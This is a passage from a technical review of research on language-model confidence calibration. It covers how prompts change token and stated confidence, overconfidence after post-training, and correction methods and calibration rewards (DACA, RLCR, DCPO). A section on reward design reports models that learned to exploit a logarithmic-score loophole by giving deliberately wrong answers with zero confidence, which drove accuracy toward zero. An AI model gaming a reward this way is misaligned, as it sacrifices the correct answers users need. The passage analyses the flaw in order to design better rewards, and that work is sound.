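Kim and Kang tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gave 20 settings. Each model answered every question once, using the prompt from Tian and colleagues. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and measured the answer's token confidence (the geometric mean) after different texts. These texts included the bare question followed by "Answer:" and the full prompt that had produced the answer, followed by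 "Guess:". The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

| Measure | Average confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question | 15% | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 73% | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not reported | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two average ECEs for token confidence are almost equal only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. In a typical setting, changing the text moved the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap's average size after the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the text reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated, by a margin too large to be chance.

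Whether token confidence was better calibrated after the bare question or the original prompt depended on the model's accuracy. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. When accuracy was above 50%, the original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of 10 settings, because high confidence suits a model that is usually right. It did not give better calibration in any setting where accuracy was below 50%.

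Rescaling can't remove the whole effect, because the text also changed the ranking of the answers. The AUROC of token confidence was higher after the original prompt in every setting. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than token confidence by 13 points of AUROC, while one who used the original prompt would conclude that token confidence is better by more than 5 points.

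Most of the improvement in ranking came from telling the model to give only a short guess, and asking for a probability made almost no difference. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, such as "The novel *Solaris* was written by…", which makes "Stan" an improbable first token even if the model would name the same author every time. If the probability of "Stan" falls from 70% to 5% in the example above, the geometric mean falls from 88% to 36%, although the model's distribution over authors may not have changed.

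This also complicates comparisons of base and post-trained models. In base models, changing the text had about half as much effect on the ECE gap and improved the ranking in only 9 of 20 settings. However, several of these models contributed few answers because they often ignored the requested format. Giving both versions the same prompt may therefore favor one of them. Multiple-choice tests are less affected. When the models answered with a letter, the AUROC gap shifted by only 0.043 on average, and the ECE gap shifted by less than 0.06 in four of the five models.

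Kim and Kang's results explain how careful comparisons of stated and token confidence can reach opposite conclusions about the same answers. They can't settle the disagreement between the two studies from 2023, because Kim and Kang didn't measure sampled confidence. Sampled confidence should be less sensitive to wording if researchers group the answers by meaning, but it still depends on the prompt and the temperature. Tian and colleagues, for instance, sampled from Claude at a default setting that discards the least likely tokens, which makes a model look more certain.

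### Confidence in the model's own answer

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports an experiment with six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Researchers presented each of a question's four options either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

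The models were more confident when the option appeared as their own reply. The average difference was 16 points when researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage and 27 points when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. One might have expected the opposite, because models often flatter their users.

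The researchers presented every option this way, including those a model would never have picked, so the effect can't come only from models choosing answers they believe. But some of it may be due to other differences between the prompts. The prompt that showed the answer as the model's own reply used several messages and referred to "your answer", while the other used a single message and referred to "the answer".

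The confidences were also incoherent. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% for options presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for options in the user's message. ECE was also higher for the model's own replies, but this follows almost automatically from the higher confidences. Three-quarters of the options were wrong, so lowering inflated confidences brings them closer to the actual accuracy, even if the model is no better at recognising the right option.

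Kim and Kang found that models had a weaker preference for their own answers without being told who wrote them. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer about 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right one. This may just mean that the model still judged its answer to be correct.

Stated confidence in these small models was also poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The models gave the right answer only 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a right answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11 points.

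Rewording a prompt also changes the confidence that more capable models report. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to rate the same answers again, using prompts that meant the same thing. The average confidence in an answer moved by 4 to 8 points, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a program sends answers below that threshold to a person for checking, rephrasing one sentence in the prompt changes which answers it sends.

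### Instruction tuning and each kind of confidence

Two studies from 2026 report seemingly conflicting effects of instruction tuning on the calibration of stated confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the expected calibration error of stated percentages was higher for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model in all six pairs, and the average rose from 0.39 to 0.61. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* used 1,000 questions in each of seven languages and found that tuning consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence.

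Much of this probably comes from differences in what the models had to rate. The study that found harm asked for confidence in all four options, only a quarter of which were right. The multilingual study asked for confidence in the answers that models gave. If a model says 90% about everything and chooses the right option 70% of the time, its confidence is 20 points too high for the answers it chooses, but 65 points too high across all the options.

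In the multilingual study, token confidence was the best calibrated, followed by sampled confidence, hedging phrases such as "probably", and stated percentages. The researchers converted the hedging phrases into numbers using native speakers' judgments. The order partly reflects the multiple-choice format, which suits token confidence. Even in this format, tuning made token and sampled confidence less well calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as happens when a model learns something but becomes overconfident about it.

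*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports a different order for long scientific answers. It uses 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven question sets. The answers averaged 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems and about 2,400 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

In a preliminary test with short answers, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, so their token confidence was almost the same for every question. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one option, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs more and were often as well calibrated as base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference,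 but they had no access to the details. Their Qwen3 result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Yaldiz and colleagues that the final letter had a probability above 99% in nearly all of the Qwen3 replies they examined.

For the long answers, stated confidence showed no relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models and only a slight one in some reasoning models. The only well-calibrated measure was agreement among the conclusions of ten responses. This suggests that sampled confidence can stay calibrated after post-training when a model has to work through a problem, perhaps because errors in a long chain of reasoning lead to different wrong conclusions.

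This result is limited in scope. On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each option separately as right or wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. The summary measure was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, which gives a nearly empty bin as much weight as a full one. A high correlation shows that accuracy rises with confidence, but the two can still differ. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this part because they couldn't handle the task, so the result doesn't show whether post-training changed anything.

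### When every sample repeats the error

Short factual answers are a harder case for sampling, because a sharpened model can give the same wrong name every time. Researchers often measure the spread of the samples by their semantic entropy. They group the sampled answers by meaning and calculate

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k,$$

where q_k is the share of samples in group k. In the *Solaris* example, the shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a semantic entropy of 0.80. High semantic entropy is supposed to warn that an answer may be wrong.

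Huang and colleagues counted confident errors before and after post-training. They report that 68.4% of confident errors in aligned models recurred when they drew ten new samples for the same questions. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in instruction-tuned models, barely better than chance.

The recurrence figure is for Mistral-7B at a temperature of 0.7, and the corresponding figure for Qwen3-8B is 72.3%. The low temperature explains part of this recurrence, since only 44.1% and 49.5% of the errors recurred at temperature 1. The way errors were selected also explains some of it, because an error counted as confident only if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. A four-token answer that meets this condition has a probability of at least 81% at temperature 1, so the model should usually repeat it. The lower figures at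 that temperature suggest that many replies were longer, or that Huang and colleagues counted an error as recurring only if nearly all the samples repeated it.

Raising the temperature didn't make the samples much more useful. The right answer appeared in about 12% of new samples from Mistral-7B and 11% from Qwen3-8B. The AUROC of agreement was close to chance, at 0.548 for Mistral-7B and 0.525 for Qwen3-8B, presumably because right answers also became more varied.

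The fall from 0.78 to 0.51 is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear which answers the two figures cover. Its detailed tests of other warning signals used 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each model. Sampling is bound to do badly on such a selection, because it includes only answers whose wording the model was nearly certain of. If the 0.51 figure comes from a similar selection and the 0.78 figure doesn't, post-training caused only part of the fall.

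Those detailed tests also show that the models retained some information about their errors. Among these near-certain answers, agreement between ten samples separated right from wrong little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Token confidence did better, at 0.661 and 0.723, even though all of it lay between 95% and 100%. In a separate test on 4,000 confident answers, a simple classifier reached 0.804 using the activations of a Mistral model that had gone through ten passes of DPO.

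### Faithful reports and calibrated reports

A model's stated confidence can be accurate in two senses. It is *faithful* if it matches the model's answer distribution, and *calibrated* if it matches how often answers stated with that confidence are correct. For example, if an answer is stated with 80% confidence, faithfulness requires that the model give that answer in 80% of samples, while calibration requires that 80% of the answers stated with that confidence be correct.

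When a model's answer distribution is calibrated, one confidence number can be both faithful and calibrated. In the earlier 70/30 example, the base model's stated confidence in answer A should be 70% by either standard. Once reward training has made the model always answer A, a faithful report would be 100%, but a calibrated one would still be 70%. Users need the calibrated report to decide whether to trust the answer and the faithful one to predict what the model will do next time.

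Meyer and colleagues provide some evidence that models can state low confidence in answers they give consistently. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 99 TriviaQA questions, stated their confidence, and then answered each question three more times. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with the three extra answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet.

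DeepSeek made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Agreement can't distinguish these four from right answers with unanimous support. Even if every right answer had been unanimous, agreement's AUROC could have been at most 0.78 (five of nine errors detected, plus half credit for the four ties). Stated confidence reached 0.956, so the model must have expressed more doubt about most of those four errors than about most right answers, even though its extra answers all repeated those errors.

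The sample is small, with only nine errors for one model and eight for the other. Three extra answers are also a crude measure, since a model that gives an answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all three about half the time. More samples might have revealed some of the same doubts. Sonnet's agreement score had a Brier score of 0.148, at least two-thirds of which came from right answers that the extra samples failed to match, so sampled confidence was too low on those questions.

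Asking for more than one number might bring stated confidence closer to the whole answer distribution. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models list every plausible answer and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Compared with asking for one answer and one confidence, this lowered GPT-4.1's average ECE on three sets of multiple-choice questions from 0.263 to 0.136 and raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760, while accuracy hardly changed.

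Much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from requiring the probabilities to sum to 100%. Without this requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.223, and rescaling the probabilities afterwards reduced it to 0.109. This fits the earlier finding that models' separate confidences in four options can total 300%. Wang and colleagues compared the stated distributions only with the right answers, so their results show that calibration improved, but not whether the distributions matched the models' own samples more closely.

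Research on introspection comes closer to testing faithfulness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that asked models to predict their own replies to hypothetical prompts. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did this fairly well, but when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, no model tested was much better than chance at predicting which one it would use. A report of uncertainty would be most useful in such cases. In another study it reviews, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. The paper takes this as evidence that a model has special access to what it has learned, but not as evidence that it is aware of how it processes a question.

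Training that changes a model's behavior can also change what it predicts about itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that its replies began with particular, randomly chosen words, then asked the model what its first or second word would be. The model became better at naming the words it had learned to produce, although the training had included no questions about the model. The test allowed only 50 possible words, and the model may simply have learned to associate each question with its word.

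A model can predict one likely word much more easily than it can report that 70% of its answers will name Lem and 20% Strugatsky. The adapter experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that base models often contain the information for such a forecast, at least when they answer directly, but extracting it took extra training. One could test a model's forecasts directly by asking it what share of 100 replies would give each answer, then sampling 100 replies and comparing. Repeating the test after every stage of post-training would show whether the forecasts change to match the model's answers as those become more concentrated.

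## Experiments that try to restore calibration

If post-training makes a model more accurate but also overconfident, developers would like to correct the overconfidence without losing the accuracy. Whether they can do so depends on how much information the model retains about which answers are doubtful.

### Recoverable and lost information

In the earlier example, version C of a model states 99% confidence on easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 80% on hard ones, where it is right 50% of the time. Correcting these numbers lowers its Brier score from 0.219 to 0.170 (lower is better). Another version might state 99% on both kinds of question. Since the stated confidence doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, the best correction is to lower it to 70%, the overall accuracy, which reduces the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.210. Both corrected versions have an ECE of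 zero, but only the first helps a user decide which answers to check.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They then trained a second copy of the base model to read each question and solution and predict whether the answer was right. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.66. On mathematics problems it reached 0.78, compared with 0.47 for stated confidence. The solutions evidently still contained signs of error, but extracting them required a second large model and labelled answers.

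A weaker classifier recovered much less. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness after GRPO, and its average AUROC on mathematics was only 0.575. They conclude that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations so badly that later correction is ineffective. But their network received only token probabilities, not the solution text or the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that the model had lost the information about correctness.

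### Rescaling after training

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Developers collect questions with known answers, find the temperature that gives the model the best logarithmic score on them, and use that temperature from then on. This leaves accuracy unchanged on multiple-choice questions.

For version C, the best temperature is about 2.5. It turns 99% into 86% and 80% into 64%, and lowers the Brier score to 0.180. Fully restoring calibration requires a more flexible correction, because no finite temperature can bring 80% down to 50%.

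Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's confidence instead. The obvious way to do this is to choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, but this makes the model underconfident. Suppose a question has two options, and the post-trained model gives A 95% while the base model gives it 40%. No temperature can take A below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, with 50% for each option. Disagreements like this push the fitted temperature up, even when the post-trained model disagrees because it has learned something. (Luo and colleagues state the infinite-temperature result for any number of options. With four options, however, the best temperature can be finite, for instance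 when both models put nearly all their probability on the same two.)

Their method, DACA, therefore uses only the questions on which both models choose the same answer. The two models are right equally often on those questions, so confidence that is well calibrated for one is also well calibrated for the other. The table shows the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

| Model | Before correction | DACA (no labels) | Temperature fitted with labels |
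|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as the labelled method, but MMLU has few labelled validation questions per subject, which puts the labelled method at a disadvantage. The base model doesn't have to be the one the post-trained model was made from. For example, using Gemma 3 12B as the base model lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

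Luo and colleagues also corrected the calibration of three successive stages of a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, again on medical questions. This directly tests whether the later stages destroyed information.

| Stage | ECE before → after DACA | Brier score before → after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

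Before correction, the model's Brier score was clearly worse after DPO than after SFT alone. Correcting with a single temperature made the scores practically equal, so the damage from DPO was recoverable on these questions. RLVR added almost no further damage.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, try to use the disagreements too. They read off a provisional answer at every layer of the pre-trained and post-trained models. When the final answers agree, the two models go through nearly the same intermediate steps, and the post-trained model only ends up more confident. Their method, Dual-Align, then gives more weight to matching final confidence. When the final answers differ, the models diverge abruptly at some middle layer, and Dual-Align gives more weight to matching how gradually each model settles on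 its answer after that point. The method still produces only one temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted with labels. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 0.167 to 0.024, compared with 0.051 for DACA and 0.023 for the temperature fitted with labels.

A temperature that works on one kind of question may fail on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature either on Alpaca, a general collection of questions and answers, or on questions like those in the test. The table shows ECE.

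| Model | No correction | Fitted on Alpaca | Fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single temperature fitted on questions similar to the test questions removed more than 80% of the calibration error in the Llama and Mistral models and about half in the other two, which had less error to begin with. Fitting the temperature on Alpaca instead made calibration worse in two of the models. A chatbot answers every kind of question, and its developer can't know in advance which temperature each kind needs.

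Jin and colleagues fine-tune the model to answer correctly while adjusting the training loss so that its predictions on held-out questions have higher entropy. After training on Alpaca, all four models had a lower ECE than before (between 0.038 and 0.105). But Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and when the training questions resembled the test questions, temperature scaling did better on every model. Raising entropy helps only because these models start out overconfident, and it would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

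### Fine-tuning on correct answers

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines when fine-tuning can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. The paper defines a threshold, which is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable" because it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it is "non-calibratable" because it would have to lose accuracy to reach an ECE of zero.

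The second category is less of a law than this suggests. If a model could represent any set of probabilities, the most accurate calibrated model would be right every time, and no model could exceed the threshold. The threshold must therefore come from limits on what a given network can learn, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to calculate it. The threshold also doesn't rule out correcting a model's confidences from outside, since replacing each one with the success rate of its group gives an ECE of zero on those answers at any level of accuracy.

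The experiments trained four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The first method, CFT, is in practice ordinary SFT on the correct letter, since adding a penalty for miscalibration made little difference. The second, RCFT, includes the penalty and also trains the model to predict the question text. Each table cell shows ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
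|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 (62%) | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 (43%) | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 (62%) | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 (63%) | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

CFT improved calibration and slightly raised accuracy, which supports the claim that preference-trained models are usually calibratable. It also left the models about as good at producing replies that judges prefer. Xiao and colleagues interpret the higher ECE after RCFT as a sign that the models had crossed the threshold. But RCFT's large accuracy gains didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge, a different set of science questions, where its accuracy was within about 1.4 points of CFT's. The extra training may have taught the models something specific to the original question sets, so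 the rise in ECE is weak evidence that higher accuracy itself worsens calibration.

CFT's success also did not carry over to a second study. Jin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, tried it on the same four models. After training on similar questions, each model had an ECE of about 0.24, which for three of them was worse than with no correction. Accuracy rose further than in the first study (to 72% for the Llama model), so training may have run too long. Temperature scaling had done worse than CFT in the first study but did much better in the second.

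### A reward for accuracy and honesty

Instead of repairing a model afterwards, developers can change the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model reason, give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it, and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

They call training on this reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The first term is the usual reward for a right answer, and the second is the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

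$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Accuracy and honesty therefore don't conflict at the optimum. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% gives an expected reward of 0.49, while reporting 99% gives 0.41. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance and reporting 30% gives only 0.09.

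Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which had caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets.

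| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower confidence overall. The RLVR model was right 63% of the time, so stating 63% for every answer would have lowered its score from 0.37 to 0.23. RLCR reached 0.21, and this further gain of 0.02 is more valuable because it comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which the RLVR model's stated confidence did not do at all.

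Most of the improvement came from the new reward rather than from the model discussing its doubts before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the two separately. Asking the RLVR model for the same discussion lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the discussion still had an ECE of 0.09.

On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate classifier had the same ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short round of SFT on written discussions of uncertainty, before the reinforcement learning, closed the AUROC gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model tended to put numbers in the answer field, even when its reasoning had reached a correct answer in words. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought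 accuracy back to 49.8%.

Results also depend on the starting model. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 with RLVR to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, but from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. An average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. Results on some individual datasets are misleading. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the RLVR model looked well calibrated because it states 85% to 100% confidence on every question.

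A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". In the same experiments, it left an ECE of 0.31 because it trains a model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by using the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The squared error can't be replaced with just any proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score in its place, the expected reward for an honest report is

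$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At p = 0.5 this is −0.19. A model that gives an answer certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and gets a higher reward, 0. Tan and colleagues calculate in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026) that this strategy yields a higher reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

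They also derive a general test. Suppose a reward scheme pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and honest reports are optimal. An honest model earns p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). As p rises, this changes at the rate

$$f(p) - g(p) + \bigl[\,p f'(p) + (1-p)g'(p)\,\bigr],$$

and the bracket is zero because honesty is optimal. Better answers therefore earn more as long as a right answer never pays less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. For RLCR, the difference f − g is 2p, which is never negative. With the logarithmic score it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative below 27% and falls without limit as p approaches zero. No fixed bonus for right answers can make up for that at every p. A larger bonus, or a limit on how extreme the stated confidence may be, can confine the problem to tiny probabilities.

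Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table's second column gives the average reward for an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under every scheme. The other columns show accuracy after training.

| Reward | Honest answer at 30% | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
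| Right answers only | 0.30 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, minus twice the squared error | −0.12 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers, plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The schemes that reward wrong answers reduced accuracy, and the proportional loss was greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both mixed schemes that fail the test reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA, which includes all the relevant paragraphs, the logarithmic scheme lowered accuracy by only one point.

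A model doesn't always learn to exploit the loophole. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic score with their larger model, accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5% and did not collapse. But in a toy task whose prompt explicitly allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence, the same reward produced that answer almost every time.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that all pass the test but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Each reward is in theory highest for a perfectly honest report, but training did not reliably reach that optimum. The trained models mostly erred in whichever direction was penalized less. One of these rewards also lowered accuracy on easy problems in the difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%, although it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

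### Whether the two goals conflict during training

Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy often conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. In their proof, right replies have higher confidence on average than wrong ones, so making right replies more frequent raises the model's average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering that average.

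The proof concerns whether confidence moves towards the model's current accuracy. It treats that accuracy as fixed, although the other update is raising it. Suppose training moves one percentage point of probability from wrong replies to right ones. Accuracy rises by one point, and average confidence rises by one point multiplied by the difference between the confidence of right and wrong replies. That increase is at most one point and usually much less. Under the paper's assumptions, better accuracy therefore narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, or leaves it unchanged.

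A combined reward could slow learning even though its optimum is right, because it gives a model much less incentive to improve on hard problems. When a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward under RLCR is p², where p is its chance of success. Raising p from 5% to 10% therefore adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under plain accuracy. Raising p from 80% to 85% adds 0.083 under RLCR, more than the 0.05 it adds under plain accuracy.

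The confidence term can also reinforce the wrong parts of a reply. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, plain GRPO gets no training signal from them. Under RLCR, the attempt with the lowest stated confidence gets the highest reward, so training makes that whole reply more likely, including its faulty reasoning. Such effects may average out over enough samples and training steps, but real training runs are short and noisy.

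Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, separates the two goals by applying the reward for a right answer only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target confidence is the average of the reply's outcome (0 or 1) and the success rate of all eight replies to the same question, which is less noisy than a single outcome. They trained Qwen3-8B with each method on the same mathematics problems. In the table, all three models state their confidence, and the averages cover five test sets.

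| Method | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AIME24 | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 88.0% | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR did well on the easier MATH-500 but fell behind on the competition problems of AIME24, as expected from the weak incentive on hard problems. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the shortfall is about two problems. But RLCR also trailed DCPO with two other models and on programming tasks, where its accuracy on one set was 26.7% against DCPO's 31.4%. DCPO's advantage is mainly in accuracy, since the two methods have nearly the same average ECE.

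Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the replies to a question are right and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.8 for a right reply and 0.3 for a wrong one. Stating 80% gives an average error of 0.20, while stating the calibrated 60% gives 0.24, so the model gets more reward for being overconfident. On a question with a 40% success rate, it gets more reward for being underconfident by the same amount. A squared error would remove this incentive and keep the separation.

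An experiment by Damani and colleagues suggests that training confidence separately from answers isn't always better. They took a finished RLVR model and used the Brier score to train only its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The model had learned to state lower confidence but had learned little about when to do so. This experiment started with an already sharpened model, whereas DCPO trains answers and confidence together, so the timing may matter more than the separation.

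RLCR improved the calibration of stated confidence with little loss of accuracy in some experiments, and DCPO did so with no loss in some. These results are good evidence against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and calibration, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters on questions with checkable answers.

### Repairing the answer distribution

All of these rewards leave the model's answers concentrated. In the 70/30 example, where the model can't tell which questions have the answer B, the best policy under RLCR is to answer A every time and state 70% confidence. The stated confidence is calibrated, but repeated sampling would still suggest complete certainty.

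A model that keeps the calibrated 70/30 split gets fewer single samples right than one that always gives the more likely answer (58% instead of 70%). Developers can avoid most of this loss by training the model to keep the calibrated distribution, then taking a majority vote or lowering the temperature when someone needs a single answer. Fan's proposal follows this logic by removing the sharpening term from the reward, so that training improves the Brier score of the answer distribution. The main results come from simulations like the one described earlier, so it is still uncertain whether large language models would benefit as much.

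Huang and colleagues limit how far DPO, a preference-training method, can widen the margin between the preferred and the rejected reply. They report 35.3% fewer confident errors than with standard DPO. This reduction is small compared with the increases of tenfold or more that they counted in released models, though those counts were inconsistent.

A model could also give several answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. Tan and colleagues cite 1966 work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill on scoring people who answer this way and who earn a bonus if the right answer is on their list. In the 70/30 example, such a reply would give A 70% and B 30%, so a user would see the minority answer without sampling the model repeatedly. Damani and colleagues consider a complete distribution more useful in some cases, but generally impractical when a question has very many possible answers.

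## Effects on users and on honest reporting of uncertainty

Most people who use a chatbot see only its text. Good internal calibration helps them only if the model's wording shows them which answers to doubt and they act on the warning.

### What readers can tell from an answer

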